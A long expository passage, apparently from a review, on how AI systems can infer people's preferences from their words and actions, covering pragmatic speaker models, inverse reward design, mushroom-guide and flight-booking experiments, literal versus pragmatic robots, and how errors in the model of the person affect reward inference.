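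This model has the same structure as the Rational Speech Acts framework, but it can give different numbers because its speaker maximises an average reward, while the standard Rational Speech Acts speaker maximises the logarithm of a probability. If a right guess in the three-object game is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, a speaker who cares only about outcomes gives a false message a utility of 0, like any other message that leads to a wrong guess, instead of minus infinity. The speaker therefore sometimes sends a false message. At β = 4, Bob gives the triangle a probability of 0.68 on hearing "red", compared with 0.93 in the earlier model, and gives the blue square 0.19.

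The choice set can include actions as well as words. A person watching a robot could speak to it, push its arm or switch it off, and Jeon and colleagues propose treating the choice between these as further evidence of what the person values. If someone switches the robot off when they could have said "a bit to the left", the robot was probably making a more serious mistake than being slightly too far to the right.

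### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that even a reward function written in code is only evidence of what the engineer wants, because the engineer wrote it with certain situations in mind. They call the written function a proxy for the true one, and assume that engineers tend to choose proxies that produce good behaviour in the training environment.

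In their model, each behaviour has features, such as the number of steps on grass, and a reward function gives each feature a weight. Let φ̃ be the average features of the robot's behaviour when it follows the proxy in the training environment. The probability that the true weights are w is then:

P(w | proxy) ∝ [exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)] × P(w)

The product w·φ̃ measures how good that training behaviour is according to w. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy the engineer could have written. The engineer uses the proxy to choose how the robot will behave in the situations they foresee.

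Suppose an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The training maps contain only dirt, grass and targets, and the engineer doesn't think about lava. Later the robot faces a map with lava in the way. The engineer's proxy reward has no penalty for it, so a robot that takes the reward literally drives straight into the lava.

Under inverse reward design, the missing penalty does not change the robot's belief about lava if the robot's prior treats the weights as independent. No behaviour in training touches lava, so the weight on lava affects neither w·φ̃ nor Z(w).

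The result would be different if the training maps had included lava, because leaving something out is informative only if the author had a reason to put it in. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that lava is harmless or that crossing it carries a penalty of 1. A detour carries a penalty of 0.1, and the engineer can write a proxy that ignores lava or one that forbids it. At β = 5, an engineer who minded lava would ignore it with probability 0.01, and one who didn't mind would do so with probability 0.62. After seeing a proxy that ignores lava, the robot would lower its probability that lava is harmful from 0.50 to 0.02.

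A robot that is uncertain about lava may still cross it if it maximises expected reward, because a short cut through lava can look acceptable when the robot averages over its beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot draw a sample of reward functions from the posterior and plan for the worst of them. In simulated maps, this robot reliably avoided lava when it could identify each type of terrain. It did less well when the proxy relied on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to find weights on its raw sensor readings that matched behaviour planned from those labels, and work out how uncertain to be about the weights.

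Planning for the worst also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. The researchers expect that asking the engineer will work better. Their model treats the engineer's mistakes as random, although people often make the same mistake repeatedly. The tests provide little evidence about real engineers, because the researchers generated the proxies themselves.

The same reasoning applies to standing instructions in ordinary language. Suppose a user tells a booking assistant to "always take the cheapest room" while planning trips to cities where every listed hotel is decent. If the assistant later books a trip to a town where the cheapest room is a bunk in a shared dormitory, the instruction is weak evidence that the user would accept the bunk. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models a similar idea by assuming that, once the true reward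 is fixed, the proxy is independent of the environment in which the agent has to act.

### Informing a listener or changing what it does

A person talking to an assistant often has a particular decision in mind, and may choose their words to influence it. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, illustrate this with a friend about to step into a busy street. A speaker who only wanted the friend to have true beliefs would have no more reason to mention an oncoming car than a passing cloud. A speaker who wanted a particular action might say "Cross after that car passes!" Someone who wanted the friend to choose well might say "Look both ways!", which would also help at the next street.

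They give each of these speakers a utility and put it into the Boltzmann rule:

Belief-aimed: U(u) = log P(listener believes the truth | u)

Action-aimed: U(u) = log P(listener takes the best action | u)

Combined: U(u) = Σ P(listener takes action a | u) × reward of a

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) similarly distinguishes two versions of the cooperative game. In one, the shared payoff is how well the robot performs, and in the other it is how accurately the robot estimates the reward function.

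These aims are hard to separate in games like Alice and Bob's, because a listener who believes the right thing also picks the right object. Sumers and colleagues therefore designed a game with nine objects, each worth the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. The speaker states the value of one colour or shape, and the listener then chooses among three of the nine objects. A false statement can be useful in this game. If circles are worth 1 and a circle is the best object on offer, saying that circles are worth 2 makes the listener more likely to choose it.

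The table shows averages over all 84 possible sets of three objects. The last column measures how well the listener would do if it relied on the same message in other sets.

| Speaker | True messages | Reward in the current set | Reward across all sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-aimed | 100% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Action-aimed | 33% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Combined | 36% | 1.28 | 0.52 |

The action-aimed speakers more than doubled the reward in the current set, but about two thirds of their messages were false. When the combined speaker planned for all nine objects at once, 53% of its messages were true and the reward across all sets rose to 0.95. The belief-aimed speaker reached only 0.54 because it picks true messages at random, regardless of how useful they are.

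The listeners in these simulations took every message at face value. A pragmatic listener would consider which kind of speaker it was hearing and adjust its inferences accordingly. Suppose an assistant is choosing between two hotels that are identical except that one is near the station. Being near the station is worth 2, 1, −1 or −2 to the user, with equal probability, and the user can claim any of these values. The user says that being near the station matters a lot, which stands for a claim of 2. They expect the assistant to take the claim literally and choose by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, so they expect a stronger claim to make it more likely to pick the hotel they say they prefer.

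A belief-aimed user makes this claim only if it is true. An action-aimed user with β = 3 makes it with probability 0.62 whether the true value is 2 or 1, because they have the same reason to push for the station hotel in either case.

| What the assistant infers | Belief-aimed user | Action-aimed user |
|---|---|---|
| P(value is 2) | 1 | 0.50 |
| P(value is 1) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Expected value | 2 | 1.5 |

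The assistant should book the station hotel tonight in either case. But suppose next month it has to choose between a hotel near the station and one with a garden, which it knows is worth 1.6 to this user. The station hotel is better if the user was describing their tastes accurately, but the garden hotel has the higher expected value if they were only trying to settle tonight's booking.

### How far ahead the speaker is looking

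The assistant therefore needs to know how many decisions the speaker had in mind. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, represent this number by a horizon, H:

U(u) = present reward + (H − 1) × expected future reward

Present reward is what the listener will earn in the situation the speaker can see. Expected future reward is the average of what the listener will earn in situations that might come up later. When the horizon H is 1, the speaker is in the same position as the engineer in inverse reward design, who writes for a single known environment. With a longer horizon, the speaker also chooses words for situations they can't see yet.

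The speaker can give an instruction, which names an action, or a description, which states the value of a feature. "Book the Grand" settles tonight's choice, but it is no use to a literal listener in a town without a Grand. "I like quiet hotels" may help less with tonight's choice, but it applies in any town. In the simulations, speakers who could use either kind of message used only descriptions once H was greater than 2. Their descriptions also became more truthful as H grew.

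A pragmatic listener can learn about the reward function from an instruction too, but the inference depends on which other options the user could see. A request for the Grand is evidence that the user values quiet if it was the only quiet hotel on the list, but weak evidence if every hotel was quiet.

The listener rarely knows the horizon, so it can infer the horizon and the reward function together:

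P(r | u) ∝ Σ P(u | r, H) × P(H) × P(r)

The sum runs over the possible values of H. In the station example, suppose half of users think only about tonight and behave like the action-aimed user, while the other half think about all their future trips and always tell the truth. When a user says that being near the station matters a lot, the probability that its value is 2 becomes 0.72, between the 0.50 and the 1 in the table. The probability that the user is thinking only about tonight rises from 0.50 to 0.56, because those users make strong claims more often.

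In Sumers and colleagues' simulations, pragmatic listeners had the largest advantage over literal ones when the speaker had a short horizon and the listener knew it. Listeners who had to infer the horizon drew more cautious conclusions but avoided the losses caused by assuming too long a horizon. Both papers use simulated speakers who follow the model exactly. Testing whether real people choose their words this way requires experiments, such as the later ones with mushroom foraging and flight booking.

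## How well have these models recovered preferences from real messages?

To check whether a system has worked out what someone wants, researchers need to know what that person actually wants. Two experiments published in 2022 therefore assigned people a set of preferences and asked them to communicate those preferences to somebody else. In one, people chose advice for mushroom pickers from a menu, and in the other, they typed requests for flights in their own words.

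### The mushroom guides

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, recruited 119 people online to act as guides for tourists, and kept the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each mushroom in the task had a value set by its colour and texture. In the paper's standard version, green is worth 2 points, red 0 and blue −2, while spots add 1, a solid surface adds nothing and stripes subtract 1. The nine kinds of mushroom range from spotted green at 3 points to striped blue at −3.

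A guide saw a patch of three mushrooms, and a tourist would pick one of them. The guide also knew how many more patches the tourist would then visit (zero, one or three), but couldn't see those patches. The guide could give one piece of advice, chosen from nine instructions, such as "take the spotted green mushroom", and 16 descriptions, such as "green is +2". Many of the descriptions were false.

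The speaker model is the Boltzmann rule with this utility:

U(u) = (1/H) × present reward + (1 − 1/H) × future reward

This is the earlier horizon formula divided by H, which keeps the utility on the same scale for every horizon. The three kinds of tourist correspond to horizons of 1, 2 and 4, so their weights on the future are 0, 1/2 and 3/4.

The mushroom values show why the horizon should matter. "Take the spotted green mushroom" is perfect advice when the patch contains one, but only a third of the 84 possible patches do. In the others, a literal tourist picks at random, so the instruction earns an average of 0.75 points per pick across all patches. "Green is +2" earns about 1.28, because roughly three-quarters of patches contain a green mushroom.

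The guides behaved roughly as this predicts. They favoured instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for those visiting more, and 93 of the 99 used both. Their choices changed sharply between horizons 1 and 2 but only slightly between 2 and 4 (p = 0.04). People may distinguish advice for now from advice for later without counting the later decisions.

### What the listeners recovered

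The researchers gave the guides' 2,772 messages to several simulated listeners. The literal listener followed an instruction when it could and treated every description as true. The pragmatic listeners inferred which mushroom values would have made the message a good choice. One was given the guide's horizon, two assumed a fixed horizon, and one inferred the horizon together with the values. This last listener treated an instruction as evidence that the guide was considering only the visible patch, and a description as evidence of a longer horizon.

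The table shows how many points each listener would earn per pick in later patches. Picking at random would earn 0, and always picking the best mushroom would earn 1.75. The last column shows regret in a second test, in which a simulated learner combined the advice with its own trial and error. Regret is the number of points the learner lost over 25 picks compared with always choosing the best mushroom.

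| Listener | Future reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumes a horizon of 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes a horizon of 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knows the horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

The best listener, which inferred the horizon from the message, earned a little over half of the possible points from a single message. It did slightly better than the listener that knew the true horizon, which shouldn't happen if guides follow the model exactly. Presumably some guides gave short-sighted advice to tourists with long trips, or the reverse, and a listener that inferred the horizon could allow for that. In the second test, the listener that knew the horizon did slightly better. Sumers and colleagues suggest that inferring the horizon leaves a listener less certain about the values, which slows its learning.

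The researchers set β to 3 because that value worked best on these same messages, so the scores may be slightly too high. But the choice made little difference. With β anywhere from 1 to 10, the listener that inferred the horizon scored between 0.85 and 0.94, always higher than the literal listener's score.

The literal learner's regret came partly from following instructions for too long. In 57% of cases, the instruction named a mushroom that wasn't the best kind, usually because the patch had nothing better. A learner told to take solid green mushrooms kept taking them even after its own experience suggested that spotted green ones were worth more.

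### Why the guides told the truth

The speaker model assumes the guide cares only about the tourist's points, so it predicts some exaggeration. Spots are worth 1 point. The simulated tourist also chooses by the Boltzmann rule, so if a patch has one spotted mushroom and two others, a literal tourist who hears "spotted is +1" still picks one of the others 9% of the time. Saying "spotted is +2" reduces this to 0.5%. Over all patches, the exaggeration raises the tourist's average score from 0.56 to 0.64. At β = 3, a guide thinking only about later patches would say "+2" about five times for every four times they said "+1".

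Guides who gave descriptions almost always chose the true value. The simplest explanation is that people value being truthful as well as being useful, but the experiment also made the truth easy to choose. The researchers tested guides on the true values beforehand and let them look the values up at any time. The menu labelled descriptions as teaching. Guides never saw what the tourists did with their advice, so they couldn't discover that exaggerating helped, and it helped very little anyway. The result is therefore good evidence that people don't exaggerate by default, but weaker evidence about what they do when exaggerating would gain them a lot.

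The pragmatic listener lost points because it assumed speakers might exaggerate. Given "spotted is +1", it still treated +2 as plausible. Compared with the literal listener, it scored 0.42 higher on the 1,203 instructions but 0.07 lower on the 1,569 descriptions. A listener that interpreted instructions pragmatically and descriptions literally would have averaged about 0.97, more than any listener in the table.

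A better speaker model would include truthfulness in the utility. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, tested this with a new game that separated true messages from useful ones. In their first experiment, people's choices reflected both the listener's beliefs and actions. In the second, where truthfulness and usefulness conflicted, people traded them off by degrees rather than always putting one first.

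A user's preference for telling the truth, even a modest one, can change what an assistant should do. In the earlier hotel example, the action-aimed user was equally likely to say that being near the station mattered a lot (a claim of 2) whether its true value was 2 or 1. If this user also gains 0.5 utility from saying something true, they make the claim with probability 0.88 when the value is 2 and 0.28 when it is 1. The claim then raises the assistant's probability that the value is 2 to 0.76, instead of leaving it at 0.50, and the expected value is 1.76 instead of 1.5. This makes the station hotel a better booking for next month than the garden hotel, which is worth 1.6.

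### Flight requests in people's own words

The menu made the guides' messages easy to interpret, because the listener knew every message they could have sent. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) let online workers type whatever they liked while playing FlightPref, a two-player game between a customer and an assistant. The customer received made-up preferences about eight flight features, including airline, price and number of stops.

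In the first round, both players saw three flights and the customer described the best one. Each later round had three new flights, and the assistant could choose at once or ask for another message. A correct choice earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100 and asking lost 20. Customers therefore had a reason to say things that would help in later rounds. The researchers collected 2,568 messages from 813 games.

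Some customers wrote messages that were useful only once, such as "i like the flight that is $64". Others listed the airlines they liked and disliked, and many did a bit of both. The speaker model therefore mixes two ways of choosing words:

P(u | r) = λ × P_action(u | r, flights on offer) + (1 − λ) × P_description(u | r)

The action term models a customer who wants the best available flight and chooses words that will make the assistant book it. To estimate which words would do that, Lin and colleagues trained a neural network to match requests to flights. The description term is a second network's estimate of how likely a person with preferences r is to write these words, regardless of which flights are on offer. The weight λ measures how short-sighted the customer is, and they set it to 0.5.

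For example, suppose a customer asks for "the JetBlue one" when the only JetBlue flight is also the only nonstop flight. The customer might care about flying JetBlue or about avoiding stops. Either preference leads to this flight, and "the JetBlue one" and "the nonstop one" identify it equally well, so the action term gives the message a probability of 0.5 in both cases. Suppose the description term gives it 0.9 if the customer cares about JetBlue and 0.1 if they care about stops. With λ = 0.5, the mixture gives 0.7 and 0.3. If the two preferences were equally likely beforehand, the assistant's probability that the customer cares about JetBlue rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

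The action term adds evidence about features the customer doesn't mention. In one real case, the customer's message didn't mention arrival time, but the flight they wanted arrived late. The model correctly inferred that they liked late arrivals.

Each model's score was how often its inferred preferences led to the same choice as the customer's true ones, across 1,000 newly generated sets of three flights.

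| Method | Accuracy on new flights |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% |
| Action term only | 52.8% |
| Description term only | 57.8% |
| Both terms | 59.1% |
| Better single term in each round | 62.9% |
| Three of the eight preferences known exactly | 60.2% |
| Four of the eight preferences known exactly | 64.7% |

The model with both terms scored 6.3 points higher than the action term alone, which represents the older approach of working out what the person wants done and then inferring preferences from that action. It scored only 1.3 points higher than the description term alone, but both differences were statistically significant. The full model chose about as well as a system given three of the customer's eight preferences and no information about the other five.

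The description term helped most when the assistant had only a message or two, because customers tended to mention their strongest preferences first. The action term became more useful as the game went on, because customers often repeated preferences they had already mentioned, while each new choice of flight gave evidence about all eight features.

The 62.9% figure indicates what the model might gain by adjusting λ to each message, but it is probably too optimistic. The method used the true preferences to pick the term that did better, and picking the higher of two noisy scores raises the average even when the assistant could not have known from the message which term to trust. It is also hard to tell from the wording. "The cheaper the better" sounds like a general preference, but the action term did much better than the description term on that message.

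Errors in understanding requests also reduced the full model's lead over the description term. The network behind the action term chose the right flight for 74% of messages in the evaluation games. When the researchers skipped every round in which the network chose wrongly, the full model's lead after six messages grew from about 2 points to 6. A booking site could get a similar benefit by letting people click on the flight they want as well as describe it.

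Lin and colleagues also tried predicting preferences directly from the words, without calculating how likely each customer was to write them. The two versions scored 53.6% and 52.7%. Both were alternatives to the description term, which scored 57.8%, so that is probably the fairest comparison. It suggests that modelling the speaker's choice of words added 4 or 5 percentage points.

### How far the results apply to ordinary requests

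Assigning preferences made it possible to score these experiments, but it also removed much of the difficulty discussed earlier. The mushroom guides could look up the value of every feature, so they had no false beliefs like the visitor's about the locked door. A real traveller may not know how much they would pay to avoid a stop until they see the prices. But real preferences are easier to infer in one respect, because an assistant could start from the knowledge that most people like cheap flights, whereas the FlightPref model started with every set of preferences equally probable.

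Both experiments offered only three options at a time. With so few, one feature often identifies the best option, so a description can work nearly as well as an instruction even when only the present choice matters. In simulations by Sumers and colleagues, speakers relied more on instructions as the number of options grew. People choosing from a page of forty hotels may therefore give more instructions than the mushroom guides did, and instructions were the messages that pragmatic interpretation helped with.

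FlightPref comes closer to ordinary requests because its customers wrote freely, but the model still needed a list of alternative messages. For this it used short messages without digits from the training data, which works when everyone is talking about the same eight features. The researchers also evaluated the models on the 91 games with the highest scores, in which the players had communicated best, so accuracy would probably be lower for a typical pair.

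The direction of the findings should therefore generalize better than their size. People adapt their words to how far ahead they are looking, and a system can use that to learn more than the words literally mean. The experiments don't show how accurate such inferences would be when people mention their own preferences in passing to an assistant that might book anything.

### Inferring preferences through conversation

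Some well-known later work on preference learning doesn't test this, because its users say very little. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to infer a user's preferences over several interactions from which of three flights the user chose. The user's wording carried no further information. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, which describes the project, reports that language models without this training often defaulted to simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

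*Where and What* (2026) does infer preferences from free conversation. Its recommendation system can't list everything a user might have said, so for each item it compares two hypotheses, that the user likes the item and that the user dislikes it. This requires only the ratio between the probabilities of the user's message under the two hypotheses. If a shopper says "that lamp might be big for my desk", the system needs to estimate how much more likely a person who dislikes the lamp is to say this than a person who likes it. The system also allows the shopper's preferences to change during the conversation, which neither of the 2022 models does.

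*PleaSQLarify* (2026) applies the Rational Speech Acts framework to ambiguous database requests, which the system and user clarify step by step. It assumes that people save effort by saying little at first and adding detail only when the listener needs it. A user who expects a follow-up question may leave out something important, so the omission is weaker evidence of indifference than it would be in a single final message.

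The system then has to decide what to ask. In a flight task, *Value of Information* (2026) has an assistant estimate the user's preferences feature by feature, then write a multiple-choice question about one of them to help it choose among the available flights. A question's value is how much it is expected to improve the decision, so a question that wouldn't change the booking isn't worth the user's time. For the same reason, it was better to ask the visitor at the locked door before choosing a route.

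*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) instead chooses questions by how much they should reduce uncertainty about the user's tastes. In its film task, a Bayesian agent picks one of 190 possible pairs of films and asks which film the user prefers. During development, changing the agent's assumptions about the range of users' possible preferences and how consistently they answer raised its success rate from 0.29 to 0.42. The users were simulated, but the improvement shows how much asking good questions depends on the right model of the person answering. The agent learns nothing when a user answers "no preference", although that answer suggests the two films are about equally appealing.

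*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studied what a robot should ask after a person has taught it imperfectly. Somebody showing a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may keep the mug away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. The robot first identifies the features that the person taught poorly. It starts afresh on those features and keeps what it learned about the rest, so its questions focus on what was taught poorly. For each question, the robot shows the person two possible movements and asks which is better. It can also explain what it is unsure about and ask the person to concentrate on that.

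The model of the answer gives each feature its own rationality coefficient:

P(person chooses A) ∝ exp(Σ βₖ × weight of feature k × amount of feature k in A)

If the person ignores a feature, its βₖ is 0 and the answer gives no information about that feature. When the robot asks someone to attend only to the distance from people, it sets βₖ to 0 for every other feature.

In simulations, starting afresh on the poorly taught features raised the robot's score by 13% after five questions and 11% after ten, compared with a standard method. In a study with 12 people, starting afresh and the explanations each improved what the robot had learned after ten questions, and they worked best together. The sample was small. The researchers also told the robot which features it had learned poorly, so the study didn't test whether it could identify them itself. The answers were choices between two movements,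 which are much easier to interpret than sentences.

The explanations made the questions easier to answer, but participants didn't clearly prefer having them. One wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features personally. The simulations point to the same difficulty. When only one feature had been taught poorly, the explanations helped at first, but the robot's score then fell as it asked more questions. The robot had learned that the person wanted the mug kept away from people, but it never asked how much that mattered compared with keeping the mug away from the laptop.

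## What happens when the AI assumes the wrong kind of speaker?

An AI can be wrong about a speaker in two directions. It can infer too much from words the person didn't choose carefully, or too little from words they did. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan ask which assumption is safer. They define four roles:

- The literal human, H₀, pursues what they want without considering what the robot will learn from it.
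- The literal robot, R₀, makes the best possible response to a literal human.
- The pedagogic human, H₁, adapts to the literal robot, usually by teaching it, and does at least as well with it as H₀ would.
- The pragmatic robot, R₁, makes the best possible response to a pedagogic human.

The literal robot treats what the person does as a choice and infers a goal from it, so it isn't a literal listener in the earlier sense. But it assumes that the person isn't trying to teach.

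### Why the literal assumption is safer

Let U(H, R) be the payoff that a human and a robot share. Milli and Dragan prove this ranking:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

Each step follows from one of the definitions:

1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁ and no other robot can do better with that human.
2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ does at least as well with the literal robot as H₀ does.
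3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

So a robot that mistakes a teacher for a literal human does at least as well as one that mistakes a literal human for a teacher. The proof holds whether the payoff is the robot's performance or the accuracy of its guess. It also holds for any two neighbouring levels of reasoning and for any kind of human irrationality that satisfies step 2.

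The three-object game shows how large the differences can be. Suppose Alice has the circle eight times out of ten and each of the other objects once. A literal Alice sends a true message at random, and a pedagogic Alice sends the ideal one. Literal Bob always guesses the circle, because it is so common that even "red" and "not a pipe" most likely describe it. Pragmatic Bob takes "red" to mean the triangle and "not a pipe" to mean the square. The table shows how often each Bob is right.

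| | Literal Bob | Pragmatic Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic Alice | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Literal Alice | 0.80 | 0.42 |

The ranking doesn't settle which robot to build when some people teach and others don't. If a fraction p of people teach, the pragmatic robot does better on average when:

p × [U(H₁, R₁) − U(H₁, R₀)] > (1 − p) × [U(H₀, R₀) − U(H₀, R₁)]

Pragmatic Bob, who expects Alice to choose her messages to teach him, does 0.20 better than literal Bob in this game when she does and 0.38 worse when she doesn't. He therefore does better on average if more than about 66% of Alices teach. If the three objects were equally common, both Bobs would interpret every message the same way, so the choice between them wouldn't matter. The proof guarantees only that literal Bob has the better worst case.

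### A test with 60 people

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data from an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people moved across a grid of orange, purple and cyan tiles toward a goal worth 10 points. Each colour was either safe or deducted 2 points per step, which makes eight possible reward functions. One group earned money only for their own points. The other group knew that a learner would watch their route and then cross a different grid, and that the learner's points would add to their bonus. This teaching group more often visited several safe colours and looped over safe tiles.

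The robots watched these routes and guessed which of the eight reward functions was the true one. The Boltzmann rule modelled a literal human. The model of a teacher added a bonus for every step that raised the literal robot's belief in the true reward function.

The pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were, as the proof predicts. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with people who were teaching, although the pragmatic robot should have had the advantage there. That difference wasn't statistically significant, so the safest reading is that assuming that people were teaching didn't help the pragmatic robot, even when they were trying to teach.

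When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic robot outperformed the literal one, so the trouble must come from how real teachers differ from modelled ones. Part of the difference is that many people in the teaching group behaved like literal humans. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the literal group, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the teaching group. In a simulation where only 70% of people taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

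Milli and Dragan also tried a model in which each person mixes the two styles from step to step. An even mixture fitted the group best, and simulating a population of such people lowered the pragmatic robot's accuracy only to 97%. But individuals differed widely in how much they taught, and simulating those differences lowered the robot's accuracy to 90% again. At 90%, the pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified.

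People in the grid experiment were showing routes rather than writing messages. Walking over purple tiles has no conventional meaning, so the robot had to rely entirely on its model of the walker, whereas a sentence has a meaning both sides know. The mushroom experiment is closer to ordinary requests. Pragmatic interpretation improved results there with instructions but made them slightly worse with descriptions. A wrong speaker model can do harm with words too, but the grid experiment doesn't show that an assistant should give up pragmatic interpretation.

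### Predicting better and inferring worse

An obvious repair is to give the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of people. Milli and Dragan gave it the mixture model, which predicted the teaching group's steps far better than either pure model, and the robot's guesses got no better. They use a small example to explain how this can happen. Here it is with hotel requests in place of the paper's abstract symbols. Nine users send one message each:

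| Message | Users who want the lowest price | Users who want good value |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheapest" | 2 | 0 |
| "Cheap" | 1 | 2 |
| "Good value" | 0 | 4 |

Model A matches these frequencies exactly, so it predicts that a user who wants good value will write "cheap" one time in three and "good value" two times in three. Model B swaps those two figures and is otherwise the same.

The predictive likelihood is the probability a model gives to the nine messages, given each user's goal. It is (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, or 0.0033, for model A and (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵, or 0.0008, for model B, so model A's likelihood is four times as high.

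The inferential likelihood is the probability a model gives to the nine goals when it knows only the messages. Suppose the assistant starts with even odds between the two goals. Both models are certain about "cheapest" and "good value", so only the three "cheap" messages matter. Model A gives each goal a probability of 1/2 after "cheap", so its inferential likelihood is (1/2)³, or 0.125. Model B gives 1/3 to lowest price and 2/3 to good value, so its inferential likelihood is (1/3) × (2/3)², or 0.148. The model that predicts worse infers better. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, which would give 0.099 and contradict its own claim, so this appears to be a slip.)

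The reversal here depends on the starting odds. Six of the nine users want good value, but the assistant starts by assuming that half do. Model B overestimates how often these users write "cheap", which happens to offset the assistant's underestimate of how common they are. If the assistant started from the correct two-thirds, model A would score 0.148 and model B 0.128. So correcting one part of a system can make its conclusions worse if another part is still wrong.

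A reversal can also happen when the starting odds are correct. Suppose the true probabilities of a sentence are 0.06 for one goal and 0.03 for the other. A model that puts both at 0.05 is close each time, but under that model the sentence gives no evidence about which goal the person has. A model that puts them at 0.006 and 0.003 is far too low but keeps the ratio, so the resulting inference is exactly right. Milli and Dragan suggest fitting models to the inferential likelihood directly, though this takes more computation because every step must consider all the possible goals.

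### When a person can't correct a literal robot

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the pragmatic robot by arguing that it gives people more control. In their example, a person and then a robot each add one block to a stack of two. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that the person wants the wide shape, which requires the person to put their block at the side. A literal human who wants the tall shape can start with either position and picks one at random. After seeing a block at the side, the literal robot raises the probability of the wide shape only to 0.33, so it puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person had started on top, the robot would have added the side block and also completed the tall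 shape, so a person who wants the wide shape cannot get it.

Assuming that people are more rational doesn't help. If b is the starting probability of the wide shape, the literal robot's belief in that shape after a block at the side can't rise above 2b / (1 + b), even if it assumes a perfectly rational human. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. Whenever b is below one third, the ceiling is below one half, so the robot builds the wrong shape.

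The pragmatic robot takes a block at the side to mean the wide shape, because someone who wanted the tall one could have made that clear by building upward. A person can get either shape from this robot, whatever it believed at the start. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore call it corrigible, meaning the person can correct it. They argue that this advantage holds however accurate the robot's model of the person is.

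That is true of what people could get, but not of what they will get if they don't know the code. With b at 0.2, the literal robot always builds the tall shape and is right 80% of the time. The pragmatic robot is right every time with people who know the code, but only 60% of the time with literal humans, because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side. The ranking is the same as before. The pragmatic robot does at least as well as the literal one only if at least half of people know the code, or 78% if b is 0.1.

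The theory also covers only tasks in which a person can signal every goal without giving anything up. Its guarantees assume perfectly rational players, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested it without human participants. Still, an assistant could tell its users how it will interpret them, which would raise the share of them who know the code. Milli and Dragan make the related suggestion that simpler robots may be better because people find them easier to teach.

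### How much a small error can matter

No model of a person will be exactly right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that a slightly wrong model can lead to either a slightly wrong reward function or a completely wrong one.

A robot may pick the reward function under which a person's observed actions are most probable. For any set of observed actions, it is possible to construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the robot's model predicts in every situation, yet leads it to a badly wrong reward function, with a squared error more than half of the largest possible. The construction needs actions that vary continuously, such as how far to turn a wheel. The imagined person strongly favours the exact angles in the data over very slightly different ones. This barely affects their overall behaviour, but it changes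 the probability of every action the robot saw.

Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely to exist, but messages raise a similar worry. Any exact sentence is rare, so a speaker model can be nearly right about a person's language overall and still misjudge by a factor of 100 how strongly a single sentence favours one goal over another.

For the good case, they prove an upper limit:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

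The divergence measures how badly the model predicts the person's choices in the situations the person actually meets. Halving the divergence halves the limit. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly requires that once an option becomes less attractive as some reward rises, it doesn't become attractive again as that reward rises further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation problem can violate this condition.

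In their simulations, small errors in the robot's model of a person led to small errors in the reward it inferred. The simulated people underestimated how often they would slip off course, cared too much about the near future, or were still learning the task. The researchers also recorded 10 people playing a spacecraft-landing game and trained a program to imitate them. As the robot's model moved from a near-perfect pilot toward this imitation, its estimate of where people wanted to land improved. But in each test the robot had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad. With a person's preferences about hotels, many more strange answers could fit the data.

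Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also object to measuring error by the distance between reward values, because two reward functions with values near zero can be very close together and still rank all plans in opposite order. Their own measure compares rankings. It is 0 if two reward functions rank all plans the same way, and at 0.5 the two are almost unrelated.

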